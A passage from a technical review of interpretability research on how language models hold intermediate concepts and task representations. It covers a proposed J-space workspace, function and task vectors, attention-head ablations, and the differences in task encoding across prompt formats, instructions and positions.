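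This timing convinced Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability work at Google DeepMind and reviewed the paper publicly at Anthropic's request. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda (2026) accepts that models have a working memory for intermediate results, but he does not accept all the finer claims about its properties. He found the swaps in two-step recall and poetry and the ordered steps in arithmetic especially persuasive.

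Nanda's own replication gives weaker support on these points. He and two junior researchers built a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. He reports that the core claims held up, including in the experiments with multilingual prompts and misspelled words. But the poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, and in two-step recall, swapping the answer consistently worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, as would be expected if the two directions overlapped. Nanda suspects that his recall questions were too easy, and he attributes the other failures to a weaker model or his own errors. He may well be right, but for now the best evidence that the steps happen in order comes from closed models that outsiders cannot inspect.

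Other directions for the same concept might redirect an answer as well as J-lens vectors do. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by building a representation of each intermediate concept without using the lens. For China, for example, they averaged the activations from prompts that hint at China in different ways and subtracted the average over all the concepts. They split each representation into a J-space component, which typically held only 10–15% of the variance, and a remainder. Across 90 two-step questions, swapping only the J-space component produced the new answer 61% of the time, about as often as swapping the J-lens vectors (60%). Swapping only the remainder produced it 28% of the time.

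Some of that 28% could be indirect, because later layers might read the new concept from the remainder and write it into the J-space. When Gurnee and colleagues repeated the remainder swap while holding the relevant J-space coordinates at their values from an unmodified run, the success rate fell to 6%. This is the closest any J-space experiment comes to demonstrating a bottleneck, since information from outside the J-space could rarely change the answer without entering it. Edit size is unlikely to explain why swapping the J-space component works better than swapping the remainder. In the experiment where the model names something it has thought of, all the edits were the same size, yet swapping the J-space component brought the new word into the model's top five choices in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

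### One representation, several questions

The spider experiment shows that one later operation reads the J-space. In a common bottleneck, many operations should read the same representation. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by making the same edit, replacing the representation of France with that of China, in prompts about France's capital, language and continent. The model answered with Beijing, Chinese and Asia.

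The full experiment covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions about each. Only 76 of the 192 swaps made the new answer the model's first choice, or 101 when the experimenters doubled the strength of the edit. At normal strength, 42 of 48 swaps succeeded for countries, 34 of 96 for months and animals combined, and none for number words. So the evidence that several questions share one representation is strong for countries and patchy for everything else. The country questions are fairly similar, though, since each looks up a fact about a place.

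Swaps tended to fail when the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues suggest two explanations for the number words. The model may handle small numbers outside the workspace, or it may represent them along directions that do not match the J-lens vectors for those words. The arithmetic example shows that numbers can appear in the J-space, but not how the model handles a number that the prompt already states.

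The second explanation would reflect a general limitation of the lens, which has vectors only for concepts that are a single token. "Blackmail", for example, shows up only as the fragment "black". Gurnee and colleagues tried to get around this by deriving a direction for each word from the model's average activations just before that word was due, across many passages. This works for words of any length. When they used these directions to swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven in a question about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, the answer changed from Russian to German. Swapping the first fragments of the two names did not produce this change. On a set of longer concepts, the ordinary J-lens became much less effective as the number of tokens grew, while the new directions worked about equally well at every length. At least some of the swaps therefore probably failed because of the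 lens.

This limitation looks different in Qwen, because a single Chinese token can stand for a whole phrase. Nanda found that tokens meaning "what does it mean" or "this sentence" appear in the J-lens lists when Qwen reads puns, crossword clues and other ambiguous text. Pushing the activations away from these tokens made the model miss jokes it otherwise caught. He considers this preliminary, but it suggests that the J-space may contain signals about what kind of processing to do, as well as what the text is about.

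### Tasks that bypass the workspace

This view differs from others in claiming that much of a model's work does not need the J-space, even when it uses the same information. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with eight passages, none of which names the language it is written in. The model had to name the language, answer a question that depends on it, continue the passage, or say whether the passage switches languages partway through. For a Spanish passage, the experimenters replaced Spanish with French in the J-space while the model read the question. The model then named the language as French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected when a French sentence interrupted it.

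"Spanish" appeared in the J-lens lists about equally often in all four tasks, so its appearance did not mean that the model was using it. The swap edited only the tokens of the question, so the model could still attend to the unedited passage, which may be how it kept writing Spanish. But it could also attend to the passage when it had to name the language, and in that task its answer changed to match the swap.

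Line breaks differ slightly in that Sonnet 4.5 can evidently bring a quantity into the J-space when a question calls for it. Models track the number of characters in a line because this helps them predict where it will end. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage, it broke the lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the J-lens lists. Swapping the forties for the sixties had no effect, as expected when the J-space held no numbers to swap. When the model was asked how long the line was, numbers did appear, and it answered 46, or 65 after the swap. When asked for only the first letter of the number, it answered F, or S after the swap, without writing the number.

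In a broader test, Gurnee and colleagues ran the model on fourteen tasks while removing the ten most active J-lens vectors at every token position, across a range of layers. They kept the vectors for any token that was among the ten most likely in an unmodified run, to avoid deleting the answer itself.

| Effect of removing the most active J-lens vectors | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Little or no loss, even over the widest range of layers | MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), odd one out, SQuAD (copying an answer from a passage), sentiment, CoLA (judging whether a sentence is acceptable) |
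| Score falls well below that of an unmodified Haiku 4.5 | Two-step questions, analogies, Caesar ciphers, translation, summaries, TriviaQA (general knowledge), sonnets |
| Much smaller loss with written working than without | GSM8K (school maths problems), in two versions |

Accuracy on the two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero, but the model's next-token predictions in ordinary text mostly stayed the same. Gurnee and colleagues explain the GSM8K result by saying that a model does not have to hold intermediate steps in the J-space if it writes them out.

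Shao and colleagues' subspace behaves almost in the opposite way, since the tasks with worse results without it were multiple-choice questions and GSM8K with written working. The two groups used very different models, so the comparison is loose, but they are unlikely to have found the same structure.

A simpler distinction than flexible versus automatic also fits the table. In the tasks that survive, the model chooses among a few options or copies words from the prompt, while in most of those that fail it must produce its own words. Removing directions that make a model likely to say particular words might well have this effect. Exempting the likeliest tokens protects the next word, but perhaps not a word due several tokens later, which the J-lens also picks up. The two-step questions are better evidence for the workspace view because their answer comes immediately, so the exemption should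 protect it.

Factual recall is hard to classify. Gurnee and colleagues count one-step recall among the automatic tasks, yet performance on TriviaQA drops sharply, and swapping France for China in the J-space changes the answer even to a simple question about France's capital. The model may be able to use the J-space for such questions without needing it. Inserting China overrides what the prompt says, whereas removing France still leaves the word "France" in the prompt for other routes to use. If so, a successful swap shows that the J-space can determine the answer but not that it is necessary.

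The view also risks being circular. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that one could define a task as automatic if it does not depend on the J-space. By that definition, only flexible tasks would depend on it, whatever the experiments found. They do offer an independent criterion, that a model uses the workspace when it has to pass an intermediate result to whatever operation the prompt calls for. But they say they cannot yet predict whether a new task will involve the J-space.

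In another experiment, the workspace's role varied by layer within a single task. The prompts hinted at a concept without naming it, for example by mentioning croissants and the Louvre to suggest France. The model then had to name either the country described or a different one. Removing the direction for France in the early workspace layers hardly affected the model's ability to name France, but made it about five times as likely to say France when it was supposed to avoid it. An edit of the same size to another concept's direction had much less effect. Removing the France direction in the late layers made the model less likely to say France in either case. The early J-space seems to matter most when the model has to avoid an obvious answer.

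### How small the workspace is

Gurnee and colleagues got their figure of about 25 active directions by reconstructing each activation from more and more J-lens vectors until adding another improved the reconstruction no more than a random direction would. Together, the active vectors never explain more than 10% of the activation's variance beyond the share that random directions explain.

The workspace holds only a few separate ideas at a time. When the model read a list of 80 unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read so far ranked among the top 25 at any one comma, however long the list became. That count combines all the workspace layers, and in a single layer the number was one or two. With a list of animals, however, almost all the animals on the list appeared after a few items, including those the model had not yet read, so it was probably representing the category rather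 than the individual words. When the list switched from animals to colours, the animals disappeared within a few words.

Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory of the brain, think that 25 overstates the workspace's capacity, since several tokens often describe one object or scene. They compare it with human working memory, which most estimates put at three or four items. Butlin, Shiller and colleagues, in the same collection of commentaries, say the figure could also be too low, because the workspace may hold concepts that no single token names and that the lens therefore misses.

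Tasks that share a limited resource should also compete for it, and Dehaene and Naccache asked for evidence of this. The results show only mild competition. While copying an unrelated sentence, the model could keep both citrus fruits and farm animals in the J-space, and the two appeared at the same tokens about as often as expected by chance. When it had to think about citrus fruits and work out a sum, the fruits and the answer rarely shared a token. The answer reached the top five somewhere in the response in 72% of trials, compared with 95% when the sum was the only task.

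The J-space is sparse but not low-rank, because the J-lens vectors in the workspace layers span most of the residual stream. They are confined to a small subspace only in the first third of the network, where they carry no readable content. The active directions change with the topic, so a search like Shao and colleagues', which looked for a few directions on which all tasks vary, would probably miss such a structure.

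### Whether the concepts share any machinery

If the directions change with every topic, it is less clear what the tasks have in common. Butlin and colleagues distinguish a set of representations that are all easy for the model to use from a single stream, in which common mechanisms control what enters and how it affects the rest of the network. They find strong evidence that the set exists, but the evidence for a single stream is inconclusive. A model might, for example, have one mechanism that makes numbers available for arithmetic and a largely separate one that makes rhymes available for verse. The J-lens could still find both, because both affect the model's later output.

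Gurnee and colleagues looked for common machinery in the weights by feeding individual directions into the next layer's MLP block and measuring the length of its output relative to the output for a random direction. In the workspace layers, the MLP blocks amplify J-lens vectors about ten times as strongly as random directions. They amplify the directions that individual neurons in the preceding layer write to about as much as random ones. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, adds that in some parts of the network about a hundred times as many components read from and write to J-space patterns as do so for ordinary patterns.

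Some of this follows from how the lens works. The averaged Jacobian gives more weight to directions that later layers amplify, so J-lens vectors should have larger than usual effects on those layers. Butlin and colleagues make a similar point. Gurnee and colleagues provide a partial check with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to break activations down into recurring features. The features that align most closely with the J-space are also amplified most strongly. The check is only partial because the features come from a different method but the J-lens ranked them.

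The evidence from attention heads is harder to dismiss. Gurnee and colleagues selected the 1% of heads in the workspace layers that best amplify J-lens vectors and copy them between positions without mixing them up. When they switched these heads off, 67% of the top 25 words in the J-lens lists remained at the most affected layers, compared with 86% when they switched off as many random heads in the same layers. The model's most likely next token changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads.

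These heads matter much more when the model has to report what is in the J-space. In one experiment, researchers added the J-lens vector for a concept such as lightning while the model read a prompt saying that someone may have inserted a thought into its activations. With all its heads working, the model named the concept at a rate of 0.54. Switching off the selected heads lowered the rate to 0.09, while switching off random heads did not lower it.

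A small group of heads thus seems to carry many different concepts between positions, which is the kind of shared mechanism that a single stream would need. Butlin and colleagues remain cautious because the heads were selected using scores averaged over many J-lens vectors, so each head may carry only part of the J-space or copy it imperfectly. It is even less clear how information enters the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues have shown that a question can bring a line's length into it, but they have not found the mechanism. If arithmetic and poetry use separate mechanisms to write to and read from the J-space, it would be a common format for their intermediate results, and damaging the mechanisms for one task would not necessarily affect the other.

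## The view that tasks share attention heads but have separate vectors

Todd and colleagues' results suggest that one small group of attention heads serves many tasks but writes a different vector for each. This is roughly the reverse of tasks sharing a format but using separate components. The bottleneck would then be the group of heads. Disabling them should harm many tasks at once, whereas removing the vector for one task need not harm the others.

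Most of the evidence concerns in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples or instructions in its prompt. Given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a model answers "Yellow" without being told to name colours. In 2023, two groups independently found that a single vector can replace the examples.

### One vector in place of the examples

*In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) proposed that the model works in two stages. Up to some middle layer, the residual stream at the final arrow collects a description of the task from the examples. The later layers apply that description to the query, "Corn". An ordinary run can't confirm this, because the arrow's position can attend to both the examples and the query at every layer.

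To separate the stages, they first ran the examples with an irrelevant query, "Plum", so that the vector they saved would not contain the answer for corn. This vector was the residual stream at the final arrow after the chosen layer. They then ran "Corn →" without examples and overwrote the arrow's residual stream at that layer with the saved vector. If the model answers "Yellow", the vector must have supplied the task, and the model must have found the colour of corn by itself.

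Hendel and colleagues tried this in seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion weights, on 18 tasks such as giving the next letter of the alphabet, translating a French word or naming a country's capital. The patched runs kept about 80–90% of the accuracy of ordinary in-context learning. Without the examples or the vector, the models reached only 10–20%.

The model also usually follows the inserted vector when it conflicts with the prompt. In one test, the prompt's examples showed present-tense verbs changed to the past tense, but the vector came from a task that changed them to "-ing" forms. The model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time. For two other pairs of tasks, it followed the vector 77% and 78% of the time. Like the J-space swaps, these results show that the vector can determine what the model does, but not that the model needs it.

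Hendel and colleagues made 50 vectors for each task in one model, varying the examples and the irrelevant query each time. Vectors for the same task were closer together than vectors for different tasks. But each vector is the whole residual stream at one position, so this method does not show which parts of the model write the task into it.

### Building a vector from a few heads

Todd and colleagues looked for those parts among the attention heads, since only attention can bring information from the examples to the final position. They started from prompts that no longer define a task. In "hot → small, big → slow, fast → cold, tall →", the answers are all opposites of something in the prompt, but they are in the wrong order, so the model is less likely to continue with "short". The experimenters then replaced one head's output with its average output ā over proper antonym prompts, and measured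 how much this helped. The gain is the head's causal indirect effect (CIE):

CIE = P(right answer | shuffled prompt, head's output replaced by ā) − P(right answer | shuffled prompt)

They averaged this effect over many prompts and tasks and kept the heads with the highest averages. The function vector for a task is the sum of those heads' average outputs on that task:

function vector = ā of head 1 + ā of head 2 + … + ā of the last selected head

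Here is an example with invented numbers, for a model with three heads and a residual stream of three entries. Suppose "short" has a probability of 0.10 after the shuffled prompt. Replacing the output of head A raises it to 0.30, replacing that of head B to 0.22, and replacing that of head C to 0.11. Their effects are 0.20, 0.12 and 0.01. If other prompts and tasks give a similar picture, the experimenter keeps A and B and drops C. Now suppose that on antonym prompts the average output of A is (2, 0, 1) and that of B is (0, 3, −1):

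antonym vector = (2, 0, 1) + (0, 3, −1) = (2, 3, 0)

On prompts that ask for capitals, the same two heads might have average outputs of (−1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 1), which add up to a capitals vector of (−1, 1, 3). The heads' outputs therefore depend on the task. The experimenter gives the model the word "tall" with no examples and adds the antonym vector, (2, 3, 0), to the residual stream at the last position. A stream of (1, 1, 5) becomes (3, 4, 5), and later layers take that as their input.

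Single heads have much weaker effects in real models. In GPT-J, an open model from 2021 with six billion weights, the strongest head raised the probability of the right answer by about 0.05 on average. Todd and colleagues measured the effects on 18 tasks and kept ten of the model's 448 heads, because adding more helped little on most tasks. They then tested the vectors on six tasks: antonyms, capitalization, capitals of countries, English-to-French translation, past tenses and plurals.

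| Model | No examples | No examples, vector added | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples, vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion weights) | 5.5 | 57.5 | 39.1 | 90.8 |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 6.7 | 57.1 | 32.5 | 90.7 |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 8.2 | 83.8 | 52.3 | 96.5 |

*Average accuracy in percent on questions that the model answers correctly after ten proper examples.*

The vectors probably work better with shuffled examples because those prompts still show what kind of word the answer should be. On 34 further tasks with no examples in the prompt, accuracy with the vector averaged 46% in GPT-J and 74% in Llama 2. The choice of heads matters. When Todd and colleagues instead added the average of the whole residual stream in GPT-J, accuracy on the six tasks rose only to 9.5% without examples in the prompt.

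The vectors also work in ordinary sentences unlike the prompts they came from. GPT-J normally completes 'The word "limitless", means' with "without limits", but with the antonym vector it writes "finite". Over many words, it gives the opposite 55% of the time with the vector and 1.5% without it. These are all simple tasks, though, and *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* (Xiong, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) found that such vectors mostly do poorly on reversing a sequence or multi-step reasoning.

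### What the vector contains

A function vector can't contain the answer to a particular question, because it is the same for every question in the task. It might still work in a trivial way, by moving the model's representation of any word a fixed distance towards the answer. Todd and colleagues rule this out for antonyms with a short argument. If adding a vector a turned "big" into "small", adding it again would have to turn "small" back into "big":

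big + a = small, and small + a = big, so 2a = 0

Only the zero vector satisfies this, and adding it would change nothing. The antonym vector must therefore trigger a computation in the later layers that treats the two words differently. This fits the finding that function vectors lose almost all their effect when experimenters add them near the end of the network, where few layers remain to act on them.

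Part of the vector's effect comes from making certain words more likely, though how much varies a good deal by task. Applying the unembedding to GPT-J's capitals vector gives a list headed by Moscow, Bangkok and Paris. To test how much these words matter, Todd and colleagues built artificial vectors that gave words the same probabilities as the real vector did. For antonyms, matching the top 100 words gave 4.8% accuracy and matching the whole vocabulary gave 40%, compared with 48% for the real vector. For capitals, matching the top 100 words gave 58% and matching the whole vocabulary gave only 29%, compared with 83% for the real vector.

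The vector carries the choice of task, while the word to be translated or reversed reaches the later layers by some other route. In the J-space experiments, by contrast, the swapped representation was usually a concept, and the prompt specified the task.

Separate vectors can still have parts in common. Todd and colleagues tested this with lists of words. One task was to copy the first item, another to copy the last, and a third to name the capital of the first country. If each vector is the sum of a part that selects an item and a part that transforms it, one can build a vector for a fourth task by arithmetic:

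capital of last = copy last + capital of first − copy first

In GPT-J, this vector gave the right capital 60% of the time, compared with 15% for the function vector made from examples of the task itself and 32% for ten examples in the prompt. The same method failed for antonyms (7%) and French translation (6%). The results for capitals also varied between models. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the constructed vector scored 37% and the one made from examples scored 73%, while in the 70-billion-parameter version both exceeded 90%.

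Translation may divide in a similar way. *Translation Heads* (2026) reports one sparse set of heads that identifies the target language and another that conveys the meaning of the sentence. Disabling 1% of the language heads left the model unable to write in the target language. A task that experimenters count as one may therefore combine two signals from separate sets of heads.

### Function-vector heads and induction heads

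Before 2023, the leading explanation of in-context learning was the induction head. When a token repeats, an induction head attends to whatever followed it earlier and makes the model more likely to predict that again. After "Harry Potter … Harry", it predicts "Potter". This copies a pattern without needing a representation of the task. Three of the ten heads that Todd and colleagues selected in GPT-J also behave like induction heads, so it was unclear whether in-context learning relied on pattern copying or on a task representation.

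Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion weights. They scored each head for induction by feeding the model a random string of tokens twice and measuring how strongly the head attended to the right earlier token. They scored each head for function vectors by its causal indirect effect. The top 2% of heads on each score had no heads in common in seven of the models and overlapped by 5–15% in the rest. The scores were still correlated. In most models, function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked about as high for function vectors.

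The correlation complicates ablation because removing the top induction heads also removes some heads that help carry function vectors. Yin and Steinhardt ran the ablations twice, the second time leaving the top heads of the other type intact. They chose the function-vector heads using 26 tasks and tested the ablations on 19 others, with ten examples in each prompt.

Removing function-vector heads reduced accuracy considerably, whether or not the experimenters left the induction heads in place. Removing induction heads also reduced accuracy, but when the experimenters kept the top function-vector heads, the loss was no greater than from removing random heads in models with more than a billion weights. The difference between the effects of removing the two types grew with model size, and in the smallest model the effects were about equal.

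This changed the accepted account of in-context learning, at least for larger models, from copying patterns to representing the task. Yin and Steinhardt also explain why earlier researchers had reached a different conclusion. Some had studied only very small models, and ablation studies had not allowed for the correlation. Most importantly, earlier work had often measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. By that measure, induction heads do matter more than function-vector heads in all but the smallest models. Getting better at prediction through a long text evidently depends on different heads than learning a task from ten examples does, though many function-vector heads were induction heads early in training.

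Yin and Steinhardt's ablation method makes this result better evidence for a bottleneck than deleting the heads would. They replaced each head's output with its average over their collection of tasks, which would have preserved anything that all the tasks need. Accuracy still fell, so the heads must carry something that changes from prompt to prompt. This is probably the task rather than the particular question, because Todd and colleagues restored performance with averages over a single task, which blur the differences between questions.

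Tasks may not share these heads uniformly. Todd and colleagues selected heads by their average effect over all tasks, so a head could qualify by helping greatly with only a few. However, their breakdown by task shows a "fairly consistent" set of influential heads in GPT-J. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) divides the heads into writers, which support the right answer, and cancellers, which oppose it. One head opposed the right answer in two rule-following tasks but supported it in the antonym task and had little effect in the capitals task.

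*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) identifies a group of "lexical task heads" in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that also produce representations of the task. Hardly any of them are among the top 20 function-vector heads.

A head that many tasks share may also have nothing to do with task content. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) examines three heads in Llama-3.2-3B that all six of the paper's tasks use. One is an attention sink, a head that puts most of its attention on an uninformative token such as the first one. It is more likely to provide a general precondition for the tasks than content specific to any of them. Another head puts 34% of its attention on the digits in addition problems and 47% on the names in sentences where the model has to work out who is meant. This fits a shared component whose contents change with the task, although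 attention patterns show only which tokens a head attends to, not what information it passes on.

### One vector for text and images

If a vector represents a task rather than a style of prompt, it should work when the question is asked in a different form. Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024) tested this in *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, using models that accept both text and pictures. They used Hendel and colleagues' method to extract a task vector from written examples such as "Greece : Athens". Then they showed the model only a picture representing another country and inserted the vector.

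In Idefics2, the best of the three models, this produced the right answer 51% of the time on average over six tasks. Putting the same written examples in the prompt before the picture gave only 18%, because the model tended to describe the picture instead of doing the task. Examples that used pictures gave 43%. The other two models reached 32% and 31% with the vector. Always giving the most common answer in the examples would score 14%. LLaVA, one of those two models, did no better than that baseline on two of the six tasks, naming an animal's young and naming the flavour of a food.

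The layers that carry out the task can evidently use the same vector for words and for pictures. But when the examples were written and the question was a picture, the unmodified model scored low, mostly failing to use the vector that its own earlier layers had produced. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the vector's format works for both words and pictures than that the model normally takes this route.

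Two of these systems, LLaVA and Idefics2, were made by fine-tuning existing language models. Luo and colleagues also took vectors from the original language models and inserted them into the finished systems. These vectors worked at least as well as the systems' own, scoring 37% against 32% in LLaVA and 52% against 51% in Idefics2. Short written instructions can also produce working task vectors without any examples.

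### Removing a vector and removing the heads

The most direct tests of how far the damage spreads have used translation. In *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026) made function vectors from English words paired with their French, German or Spanish translations, using three models with two to three billion weights. They added each vector while the model processed a single English word, and checked how highly it ranked the correct translations among possible next tokens. Translations moved up in all ten languages tested, including Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, which were not used to make the vectors. For "password", the tokens that gained most in one model belonged to the Italian, French, Spanish and Russian words. The vector seems to represent translation in general, with only a weak preference for the language used to make it. Six to eight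 of the top ten heads were also the same for every language.

Laiyk and colleagues then projected the vector's direction out of the residual stream. Correct translations fell in the ranking for all the languages, but scores on eleven standard tests of reading, common sense and general knowledge hardly changed. The largest drop was three points, for Gemma-2-2B on a set of yes/no questions, and most scores changed by at most one point. We would expect this pattern if each task has its own vector.

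This result is weaker evidence than it looks. A single direction is a very small part of the residual stream, and Laiyk and colleagues did not remove other single directions for comparison. Their measure of translation is also generous, since a word that moves from 10,000th place to 5,000th counts as a large gain even though the model would still not say it. Most importantly, the eleven tests may not depend on function-vector heads at all. The view predicts that removing the translation vector will spare other tasks that use the same heads, so tasks such as antonyms or plurals would have been a harder test.

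Disabling heads has broader effects. In *The Interlingua Hypothesis*, Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) searched two eight-billion-weight models for heads that make a correct translation more likely, in 56 combinations of eight languages. Some heads ranked in the top 20 for all 56. Disabling the top ten for a given target language lowered translation quality about twice as much as disabling random heads in the same layers. It also weakened the models' preference for right answers over wrong ones on exam questions that involved no translation, again more than disabling random heads did. The effect was smaller on a grammar test.

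The two translation studies fit the prediction that damaging shared heads harms other tasks too, while damaging one task's vector harms mainly that task. But the studies used different models, and Brinton and colleagues found their heads differently. They compared prompts that asked for the same kind of translation but contained different sentences, which picks out heads that carry information about the sentence rather than the choice of task. They also replaced the heads' outputs with averages over translation prompts, so during the exam questions each disabled head produced output typical of translation, which might itself have hurt performance.

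Removing one task's vector should also harm another task more when the two vectors overlap more. Luo and colleagues measured overlap with cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Vectors for the same task in a language model and in the system built from it had a similarity of at least 0.89, but vectors for different tasks averaged 0.58. Projecting out one vector's direction removes a share of another's squared length equal to the square of their similarity, so at 0.58 it would remove about a third. Some of this overlap probably reflects what all the prompts have in common, because these vectors contain the whole residual stream. Function vectors, which come from a few selected heads, might overlap less. An experimenter could check by subtracting the average over all tasks before removing one task's vector, then testing the other tasks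 that rely on the same heads.

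## The view that task information is spread out

Todd and colleagues built their vectors from one kind of prompt, a list of worked examples followed by a question with a one-word answer. People also give models instructions, multiple-choice questions and tasks with several parts. The fourth view is that a model represents a task differently in each of these cases, and often spreads the information over many components or many positions in the text. A vector that works well in one experiment would then be only one of the ways the model represents the task.

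### One task in different formats

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, tested whether a task keeps the same function vector when the question format changes. They used seven relations between words, including antonyms, plurals, and cause and effect, each in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in another language, and English multiple choice. In the open format, the prompt lists pairs such as "goofy" and "serious". In the multiple-choice format, each question offers four words, and the model has to give the letter of the right one. The models were Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion weights) and Qwen 2.5 (7 and 72 billion).

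In the larger Llama, a relation's function vector from open prompts was nearly perpendicular to its vector from multiple-choice prompts. Vectors for different relations had an average cosine similarity of 0.90 when they came from the same prompt format. The vector for multiple-choice antonyms was therefore much closer to the one for multiple-choice plurals than to the one for open antonyms. The vectors still grouped by format when the model had to write out the chosen word instead of its letter.

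However, a low similarity can hide something that two vectors have in common. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first two entries of a vector depend on the type of question and the third depends on the relation:

antonyms, open = (10, 0, 1)

antonyms, multiple choice = (0, 10, 1)

plurals, open = (10, 0, −1)

The two antonym vectors have a similarity of about 0.01 (1/101), even though they contain the same entry for the relation, while the two open vectors have a similarity of about 0.98 (99/101). This is roughly the pattern in Llama. Opiełka and colleagues argue that a shared abstract concept should show up in the cosine similarity, but it may not if the format takes up most of each vector. Subtracting each format's average before comparing the vectors would be a better test.

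Their patching results suggest that some information carries over between formats. They took a head's average output in one format and copied it into a prompt with scrambled examples in another format. When they copied from multiple choice to open English questions, the best head raised the probability of the right answer by 0.23. In the other direction, the gain was only 0.02, perhaps because choosing a letter involves extra steps. One head in layer 31 ranked among the top five for every pair of formats. So a head can matter in every format even though its output looks very different in each.

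Opiełka and colleagues also looked for heads that represent a relation in the same way whatever the format. They compared each head's outputs over 1,050 prompts and scored how closely the similarities followed the relation. They call the sum of the top-scoring heads' outputs a concept vector. These heads lie at about the same depth as the function-vector heads, but the two top-20 lists share at most four heads in each of the four models.

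To compare the two kinds of vector, the experimenters gave the larger Llama a prompt with three antonym pairs, then two English words with their French translations, then "salty". With no vector added, the model gave a 49% probability to the start of the French word for "salty" and 2% to "sweet". They then added antonym vectors made from each format.

| Format the vector came from | Largest gain with the function vector | Largest gain with the concept vector |
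|---|---|---|
| Open, English | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| Open, French | start of a French word for "sweet", +31 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple choice | an opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

The concept vector is clearly more stable. One made from English examples even led the model to give the Spanish antonym when the prompt mixed Spanish antonym pairs with Spanish-to-English translation pairs, so it seems to represent "antonym" while the prompt determines the language. Concept vectors are the more abstract representation of the task, but their effect on behaviour is less clear. They can strengthen a task that is already in the prompt but can't start one, since they have almost no effect when the prompt contains no examples. The patching experiments also never picked out their heads. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the concept heads may recognise the task while the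 function heads carry it out, or that the concept heads are a backup that is rarely needed.

### Instructions and examples

A prompt can also specify a task with an instruction, such as "Map a country to its capital city", and no examples. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, adapted the function-vector method to such prompts. They replaced the instruction, rather than shuffling examples, using text that did not describe the task, such as a Wikipedia passage of similar length and probability. Then they looked for the heads whose normal outputs restored the right answer. They tested 50 tasks, mainly in Llama models with three and eight billion weights.

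In the best models, the resulting vectors raised accuracy on prompts without instructions or examples from below 20% to above 50%. But the top 20 heads for instructions were mostly different from the top 20 for examples. The two lists shared seven heads in the three-billion-parameter models and four in the eight-billion-parameter ones. Even four is about ten times the overlap expected by chance, since two random sets of 20 from a larger model's 1,024 heads would share 0.4 on average.

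If the two vectors carried different information, adding both should work better than adding one. It did in every model in the main comparison except the untuned eight-billion-parameter Llama. As a control, Davidson and colleagues added the same vector twice, and for some models this worked about as well as adding the two different vectors. At least part of the benefit therefore comes from making a larger edit.

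The heads are also not interchangeable. Putting activations from examples into heads chosen for instructions usually worked better than the reverse. Heads that handle instructions seem to play a minor part in learning from examples, but heads that handle examples help less with instructions. Individual heads also had weaker effects for instructions, which suggests that the model spreads an instruction over more heads. Davidson and colleagues did not find a common representation with their method, but they acknowledge that this does not prove none exists.

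### Where in the text the vector appears

All these vectors come from the last position before the answer. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (Li, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) examines whether models also represent the task at other positions. The researchers prompted Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters with lines such as "Q: true A: false". Using Hendel and colleagues' method, they copied the residual stream vector at the colon after "A" into a prompt without examples. This restored much of the accuracy lost by removing the examples, and on 12 of 14 simple tasks the vector worked better when it came from a prompt with more examples.

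They then tried the same with the other tokens that every example contains: "Q", the colon after it, "A" and the line break. On most tasks, the copied activations restored almost no accuracy, even when they chose the best layer each time. Yet a simple classifier could identify the model's task from nearly any of these tokens. This also worked for nine tasks that used the same vocabulary, so the classifier was not just detecting the topic of the words.

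A model can therefore carry readable information about its task throughout a prompt, even if that information can't trigger the task. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to monitor a model by reading its internal states. However, the test may miss some states that the model does use. Li and colleagues copied the state of one token at one layer, so a task that depended on several tokens together would fail. This might explain the results on two tasks in which the model had to count the colours or fruits in a short list. The model got better at both with more examples, but a vector taken after 32 examples recovered less than half of its accuracy.

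This is mixed evidence for the spread-out view. A single token in a middle layer is a very narrow bottleneck, and it was enough for most of the simple tasks. But the results count against a lasting task state that the model builds up early and keeps. Results in Qwen3 models are similar, except that activations at "Q" sometimes worked too, probably because some answers begin with the same token as the question.

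The vectors also lose their effect as the answer gets longer. In one task, the model had to pick the first, middle and last of five words, and the vector supported only the first pick. In another, it had to turn "upper, Greece, artists" into "lower, Athens, artistes", which combines an antonym, a capital and a translation. The vector again mainly supported the first part. The vectors worked better when the task was to give three antonyms in a row or reverse a list. Li and colleagues conclude that the model tends to prepare the smallest self-contained part of a task just before it is needed, and leaves the rest for later tokens.

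### Tasks with several parts

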